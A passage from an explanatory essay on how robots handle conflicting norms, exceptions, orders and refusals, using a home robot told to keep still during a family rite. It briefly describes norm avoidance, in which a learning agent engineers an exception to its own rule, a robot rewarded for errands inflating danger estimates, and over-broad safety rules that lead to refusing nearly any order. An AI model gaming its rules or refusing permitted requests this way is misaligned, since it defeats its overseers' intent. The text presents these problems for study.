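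Other claims were guesses. KTVU left open whether a software glitch was responsible. The American Bazaar said the robot "appears to be" an AgiBot X2 and suggested it might have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use. The OECD incident database entry *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* says the robots "malfunctioned or were improperly operated", but an AI model wrote that summary from news articles, so it is not evidence of the cause.

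It is also unclear whether the marching was part of the dance or the robot was stepping to keep its balance while three people pulled at it. If it was balancing, holding it harder would have made it step more. The report that it froze mid-move suggests that its joints still had power after the staff deactivated it, although the staff may have been holding it up. An app is a poor place for the main stop control when the person who needs it has both arms around the robot.

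The robot's swinging arms were a physical hazard because they could have hit a diner or knocked over a pot of hot broth. The smaller, social failure was that it danced wildly at a table where people were eating and kept dancing after the staff had plainly tried to stop it, even though Haidilao keeps the robot to entertain people and many customers laughed and filmed it.

A sensor that kept the robot's arms away from tables would have protected the sauces in Cupertino, but it would not stop a robot from dancing during the family's prayers.

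## Exceptions, conflicts and competing orders

The mother wants her robot to sit still, but if a guest had a heart attack and the robot could help, she would expect it to move, even if she had never mentioned heart attacks. Other interruptions are harder to judge, and the controller needs some way to decide which ones justify moving.

### Four interruptions

Suppose a guest collapses in the fifth minute. Whether the robot moves should depend on whether her life may be in danger and whether moving would let it do anything useful. It can call an ambulance from its place by the wall, and other people are there to help her. But if somebody needs the defibrillator from the hall, the robot should fetch it. An engineer can write this as two rules. The first requires the robot to raise the alarm when someone collapses. The second lifts the ban on moving after a collapse if someone asks the robot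 for help or nobody else responds.

If someone is about to trip over the robot, its stillness is part of the danger. Suppose an aunt is 1.5 metres away and stepping backwards towards it at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes half a second to react and then accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared to its usual 0.2 metres per second, it can move only about 16 centimetres before she arrives, possibly to where her foot is about to land. Saying "careful" would probably help more. The safety layer cannot handle this alone, because it works by slowing or stopping a robot, and this one is already stationary. The motion planner needs a rule that lets the robot give a warning when the planner predicts contact, and retreat a short way if there is time and moving would make a fall less likely.

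A child who asks a robot for water during a rite can usually wait a few minutes or ask an adult. Whether the robot should respond immediately depends on how urgent the need is and whether the child may override the mother. The controller can store the request as a goal for after the rite, unless the child seems to be choking.

Finally, the mother might say that the robot may move. As the host, she has the authority to allow this, even if nothing else in the room has changed. The controller can record her words as a permission that overrides the ban, but it also needs to record whether she meant one trip or the rest of the rite. She has permitted the robot to move, not ordered it to, so it could still leave the cup until later.

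### Ranking the duties

An engineer could settle all such conflicts with a fixed ranking, such as saving lives, then preventing injuries, then keeping still during rites, then errands. The ordered restraining bolts work this way. A ranking is easy to inspect, and it quickly resolves the cases of the collapse and the glass of water.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested something similar in a simulated rescue. A vehicle has orders to save one of five victims before a deadline. It can pick up another victim on the way, but a norm forbids it to enter hazard zones. The "dutiful" agent in effect ranks the hazard rule first, the assigned victim second and extra rescues third. Another agent also obeys the hazard rule but makes detours for other victims even if this means the assigned one will die.

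Each agent ran the same 1,000 scenarios. When crossing a hazard took no extra time, the dutiful agent saved its assigned victim in 81.1% of them, compared with 50.7% for the other agent. It also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 compared with 1.36. Ranking the original commitment above new opportunities worked well here.

Ranking the prohibition first, however, meant that the dutiful agent lost its assigned victim in nearly a fifth of the scenarios, while an agent that ignored the hazard rule saved that person in all of them. Better route planning might have prevented some of these losses, since the simplest rule-keeping agent did equally well on this measure and avoids hazards by changing its next step without replanning. But none of the rule-keeping agents broke the rule, even to save a life. A home robot that ranked stillness first would likewise stay by the wall even if the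 guest were lying on the floor.

The right order of priorities can also change with the job. Francis and colleagues describe a hospital robot that acts as a "crash cart". When it is bringing a doctor an emergency drug, the task matters more than politeness, so it may pass between two nurses who are talking. On the way back with an empty tray, it should go around them. The robot therefore needs one ranking for emergencies, another for routine trips, and a reliable way to tell which applies. Avoiding collisions should stay near the top of both rankings, since a collision could injure a nurse without helping the patient.

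### Writing exceptions into the rule

Exceptions can be more precise than a ranking. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) gave a Nao, a small humanoid robot, a rule that walking forward may harm it if there is no support ahead, unless it knows of an exception. When a person told it to walk off an edge, it refused, saying there was no support ahead. When the person insisted, it replied that walking was unsafe. The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot agreed and walked forward at the next command.

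A rule with exceptions allows a robot to explain why it refused and what would change its answer. But the engineer has to foresee the exceptions, and the robot has to detect when they apply. The Nao relied on the person's word that an exception applied. A home robot that did the same would get up whenever the child said Mum had allowed it, whether or not she had.

A learning robot may also bring about an exception on purpose, a problem called norm avoidance. Alcaraz gives the example of an automated tram that is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. The tram makes itself late by waiting at a stop for more passengers, then speeds. If the sit-still rule had an exception for people who might trip over the robot, a robot rewarded for collecting cups could learn to park in the walkway before the rite.

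Alcaraz tested remedies on six small cases, two of which involve the tram. An agent that only maximised its reward behaved correctly in one. Three versions of ranked selection that also track violations or avoidance got four, five and all six cases right. Each case has only a handful of states, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct, so the results show that the remedies can work but not how often they would in a home.

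### Weighing reasons case by case

A robot can learn to settle conflicts from rulings on particular cases, rather than having every conflict settled in advance. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulates a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past. Each reason is a default rule that leads to an obligation, and a priority order determines which obligation the robot should meet when it cannot meet both.

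The robot learns the reasons and their order from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot drives past someone drowning, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and the robot adds the rule. Similarly, the mother could tell her robot after the memorial that it should have brought Grandpa his tablets when he asked.

This spares the engineer from having to foresee everything, and the robot can give the reason it acted on. But the robot may have to make the mistake first, ideally in simulation, and it can draw the wrong lesson from a ruling. It might take "Fetch Grandpa's tablets" to mean "Grandpa's requests come before the rite". The priorities also rank kinds of reasons, however small the danger in a given case, and Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a possible weakness. In her own example, a robot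 that ranked rescue higher might push one person off the bridge to save another, which she considers arguably sound reasoning.

Numerical weights can reflect the size of a danger, but they can make a robot waver when two reasons are almost equal. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) recall Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942), in which a robot circles a mineral deposit because its order to collect the mineral conflicts with its drive to avoid damage. A home robot might likewise keep setting off for the child's water and turning back, which would disturb the family more than either choice. The engineer can prevent this by making the robot stick to a decision until something new happens.

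The three methods can be combined. A short ranking could cover life and serious injury, written exceptions could cover whatever the family can foresee, and rulings could settle the remaining cases afterwards.

### How much danger is enough?

A robot could use the seemingly uncontroversial ranking "safety first" to justify nearly any movement. It could move a cup because the cup might fall and someone might cut herself on the pieces, or go and charge because its battery might run out before the next emergency.

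Briggs and Scheutz's robot has the opposite problem. Under their rule, a goal is unsafe if there is any chance it could harm someone, and the robot may refuse unsafe orders. A robot programmed with every remote danger could refuse almost any order. If the same test decided when the robot may interrupt a rite, the ban on moving would almost never hold.

The robot therefore needs a threshold. One way to set it is to compare moving with the best the robot can do without moving, which may include speaking:

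benefit of moving = *h* × (*p*(still) − *p*(move))

Here *h* is the severity of the harm, and the two probabilities are the chances of that harm if the robot stays in place and if it moves. The numbers below are invented:

| Situation | *h* | *p*(still) | *p*(move) | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup might fall and cut someone | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| The aunt might trip, although the robot has warned her | 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
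| A guest might die, and the defibrillator is in the hall | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 |

With a threshold of zero, the robot would move in all three cases, including for the cup. With a threshold of 0.1, it would move only for the defibrillator. The formula does not include the value of a tidy table, so even a hundred cups would not count as a reason to go unless they made an injury more likely.

The danger estimates should also come from software that isn't rewarded for the errand. If training rewarded the robot for fetching cups and also let it estimate the danger, it could get more reward by overestimating the danger.

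Some rules need a probability threshold because nobody can guarantee the outcome. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) simulate a drone that carries biohazardous material through high winds and ought to avoid a playground. No policy avoids it with a probability above 0.998, so none could satisfy an absolute ban. They required a probability of 0.75 in their experiments, and recommend basing real thresholds on a risk analysis and on how much risk the stakeholders will accept.

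### "If you must move, move slowly"

The mother might say, "Do not move. If you must, move slowly and away from the people." Her second sentence states a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that applies when another rule has been broken. Such obligations are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example from the Act, which requires high-risk systems to meet certain standards and sets out, in Article 20, what providers must do if a system falls short.

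They are surprisingly hard to write down in standard deontic logic. Let *m* mean that the robot moves, and *s* that it moves slowly and away from the people. A straightforward encoding would be:

1. O(not *m*): the robot ought not to move.
2. *m* → O(*s*): if it moves, it ought to move slowly and away.
3. *s* → *m*: moving slowly and away is a way of moving.

Suppose the robot moves. By line 2, it ought to do *s*. In standard deontic logic, anything that necessarily follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory, so by line 3 the robot ought to move. But by line 1 it ought not to. As with the clashing rules for the rite and the fire, this contradiction makes everything obligatory, even driving at full speed. Philosophers know the problem from James Forrester's 1984 example, in which a person ought not to murder but, if he does, ought to murder gently.

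The same encoding also implies that slow movement is permitted, because in this logic everything obligatory is permitted. If an engineer removed the contradiction by dropping line 1 after the first breach, that permission would remain. The robot could then violate the ban once by jerking forward, and move slowly to the kitchen without any further violation.

Defeasible logics can avoid this because they need not treat every consequence of an obligation as an obligation. In 2006, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proposed a way to chain obligations:

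O(not *m*) ⊗ O(*s*)

This means that the robot ought not to move and that, if it does, it ought to do *s* to make up for it. A robot that moves slowly and away is still recorded as having broken the first part of the chain, and one that races towards the guests has broken both parts. If the engineer wrote the second obligation as a stronger rule that defeats the first, as the rule about fire did, it would wrongly permit slow movement.

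Another solution is to rank situations by preference. Holding still is best, moving slowly and away is worse, and any other movement is worst. The robot therefore ought to hold still, but if it is moving, it ought to move slowly and away, because that is the best way for it to move. These obligations do not contradict each other, and moving slowly and away is still not permitted, since holding still is better. The weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues can express such a ranking as penalties.

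The penalties have to be set carefully, though, because a faster robot is penalised for less time. Suppose a robot that has strayed one metre loses 1 point for each second of slow movement and 3 for each second of fast movement. Returning at 0.05 metres per second takes 20 seconds and loses 20 points. Returning at 0.2 metres per second takes 5 seconds and loses 15, so the robot would return at the faster speed. To prevent this, the engineer has to make the penalty per second more than four times as high for fast movement as for slow, or set the penalties per metre instead.

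The words "if you must" are also ambiguous. If the robot is fetching the defibrillator, an exception has lifted the ban, and moving slowly and away from the people would be wrong. The instruction to move slowly should therefore apply only to movements that the ban still covers.

#### Checking what happens after a breach

A robot that rarely breaks a rule in training gets little practice at behaving well afterwards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas present a way to check learning agents for this problem. Their software works out the agent's best policy, removes every action the agent would not take under that policy, and tests whether what remains satisfies a formula. To check a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another obligation has been broken, they force the agent to break the original obligation and run the test from there.

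In their small grid world, each of the drone's moves succeeds 70% of the time. The drone ought to have at least a 0.7 probability of reaching a checkpoint on its next move. If it slips north towards the playground, it ought to have at least a 0.6 probability of returning to the start, so that it can try again. The researchers forced it north and checked the second obligation from there. An engineer could likewise place a simulated home robot in the middle of the half circle during a rite and check that it retreats slowly.

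The method can handle larger problems, at least for ordinary obligations. Each check took about 20 to 25 seconds on a 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole. But in this logic, an agent's obligations are whatever its highest-scoring policies guarantee, and the drone had a duty to reach the checkpoint because the researchers put a large reward there. The check can therefore show that the rewards lead to a proper retreat, but not that they match what the family wants.

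### Who may give orders and lift them

The robot also has to decide whose orders count. Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts one. Here they are for the child's request for water:

1. **Knowledge:** Does the robot know how to do it? Yes, it has fetched water before.
2. **Capacity:** Is it physically able to? Yes.
3. **Goal priority and timing:** Can it do it right now? Only by giving up the hold, which has priority.
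4. **Social role and obligation:** Does its role oblige it to do this for this person? On most days, perhaps.
5. **Normative permissibility:** Would it violate any norm? Yes, the ban on moving.

Their software handles the last two with a short rule. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no permission to refuse. Obligations depend on the speaker's role. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can order certain goals. In the living room, any adult might be a supervisor, but perhaps only the mother could lift the rule of stillness.

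Briggs and colleagues give two examples of what happens without such distinctions. In one, a robot follows a stranger in the street because he asks it to. In the other, a robot follows a care home resident to her room when it was supposed to stay available in the common area. The second mistake resembles the child's case, since the resident's request is reasonable but the robot already has a duty elsewhere.

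If the family had made the child a supervisor, however, Briggs and Scheutz's robot would fetch the water. In their demonstration, the robot refuses an order only when obeying might harm someone, and a glass of water harms nobody. The software also describes goals by their effects, such as "moved one metre", and infers danger from further effects. The engineer would need to add a rule allowing the robot to refuse an action that a norm currently forbids.

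In his 2016 Robohub article *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’*, Scheutz writes that robots will need to represent laws, moral norms and even etiquette to judge whether the outcomes of an instructed action, "or even the action itself", might violate them. In the short trip across the living room, the concern is the action itself. The 2015 demonstrations were early tests of the mechanism, and Briggs and Scheutz said it needed more systematic evaluation.

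### How to say no

The robot should probably tell the child the real reason. In a 2025 experiment by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*), 97 Americans watched videos of a person telling a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine requests and chose one of four refusals for each, in which the robot gave no reason, said the act would be wrong, said it might fail, or gave both reasons.

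| Preferred refusal | Choices out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Participants wanted the robot to mention the norm in 89% of cases. This preference hardly changed with how harmful or difficult the request was. Some participants thought mentioning the difficulty weakened the moral point, while others thought it would discourage the person from asking again.

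The results may not fully apply to the memorial. Participants rated even the mildest request as fairly wrong, at 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, whereas a thirsty child has done nothing wrong. Participants also watched a stranger's request rather than having their own refused. Still, the finding suggests that the robot should mention the rite rather than claim that it can't carry a glass.

The refusal should also be gentle. Briggs and colleagues describe an experiment in which 58 people watched a board game player ask the robot Pepper for a hint and ask it to look for money in someone else's wallet. Viewers saw Pepper respond to each improper request both mildly and with a scolding. They found it too harsh when it scolded the player for wanting a hint, and they liked it less. They found a mild response to the wallet request somewhat too soft, but it did not clearly make the robot less likeable.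 A message on the robot's screen, such as "I'll bring it after the prayers", would be gentle enough and would not break the silence.

A child whose order a home robot refuses may keep asking. In earlier studies that Briggs and colleagues review, a hidden operator made a robot protest when people told it to knock over a tower of cans it had just built. The robot gave in after three refusals. About a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then, so the protests had some effect. But a home robot that gave in after three refusals would teach the child to keep asking.

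### When the rules change halfway through

The mother may change her mind during the rite, and the robot should not need retraining each time she does. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) describes a planner that takes in new rules as people state them. Permission is a precondition of a plan, so the planner carries out a plan only if it can show that the relevant person would allow it, and treats everything else as forbidden.

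A prohibition overrides a permission if it came later and covers everything the permission allowed, or if it is narrower than the permission, whichever came first. In one example, Karli has said that the system may share her medical records but must not tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The system can answer her daughter's question about her health, but it does not tell her husband about the prescriptions.

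Suppose the mother gives these instructions:

- **14:50:** "You may clear the table."
- **15:00:** "Do not move during the rite."
- **15:04:** "You may take that cup to the kitchen."

Clearing the table involves moving, so the 15:00 ban on moving defeats the 14:50 instruction to clear it. The 15:04 permission to take the cup is later than the ban and specifically allows something that involves moving, so the ban does not defeat it in either way. The robot may take the cup but not go anywhere else.

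If the mother had said "You may help the guests" at 15:04, the robot would still have refused to bring anyone water. The robot can help without moving, for example by answering a question, so the system treats the ban as the more specific rule. She might have meant to lift the ban, though. In an unclear case like this, the robot could ask her on its screen.

Another limitation is that the planner checks preconditions only before it starts a plan, so a robot that began clearing the table at 14:59 could still be clearing it when the rite started. An engineer could split the errand into short plans, such as driving to the table and picking up a cup, each with its own check. A supervisor could stop the robot even sooner, but the robot might then be in the middle of the half circle, where the mother's instruction to move slowly and away from the people would be useful.

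The three-page paper works through an example but reports no experiment. Its planner uses one person's wishes at a time, and Olson and colleagues leave weighing several people's norms to future work. For now, an engineer would have to name one person whose wishes the robot follows during the rite, and a second in case the first is the one who collapses.
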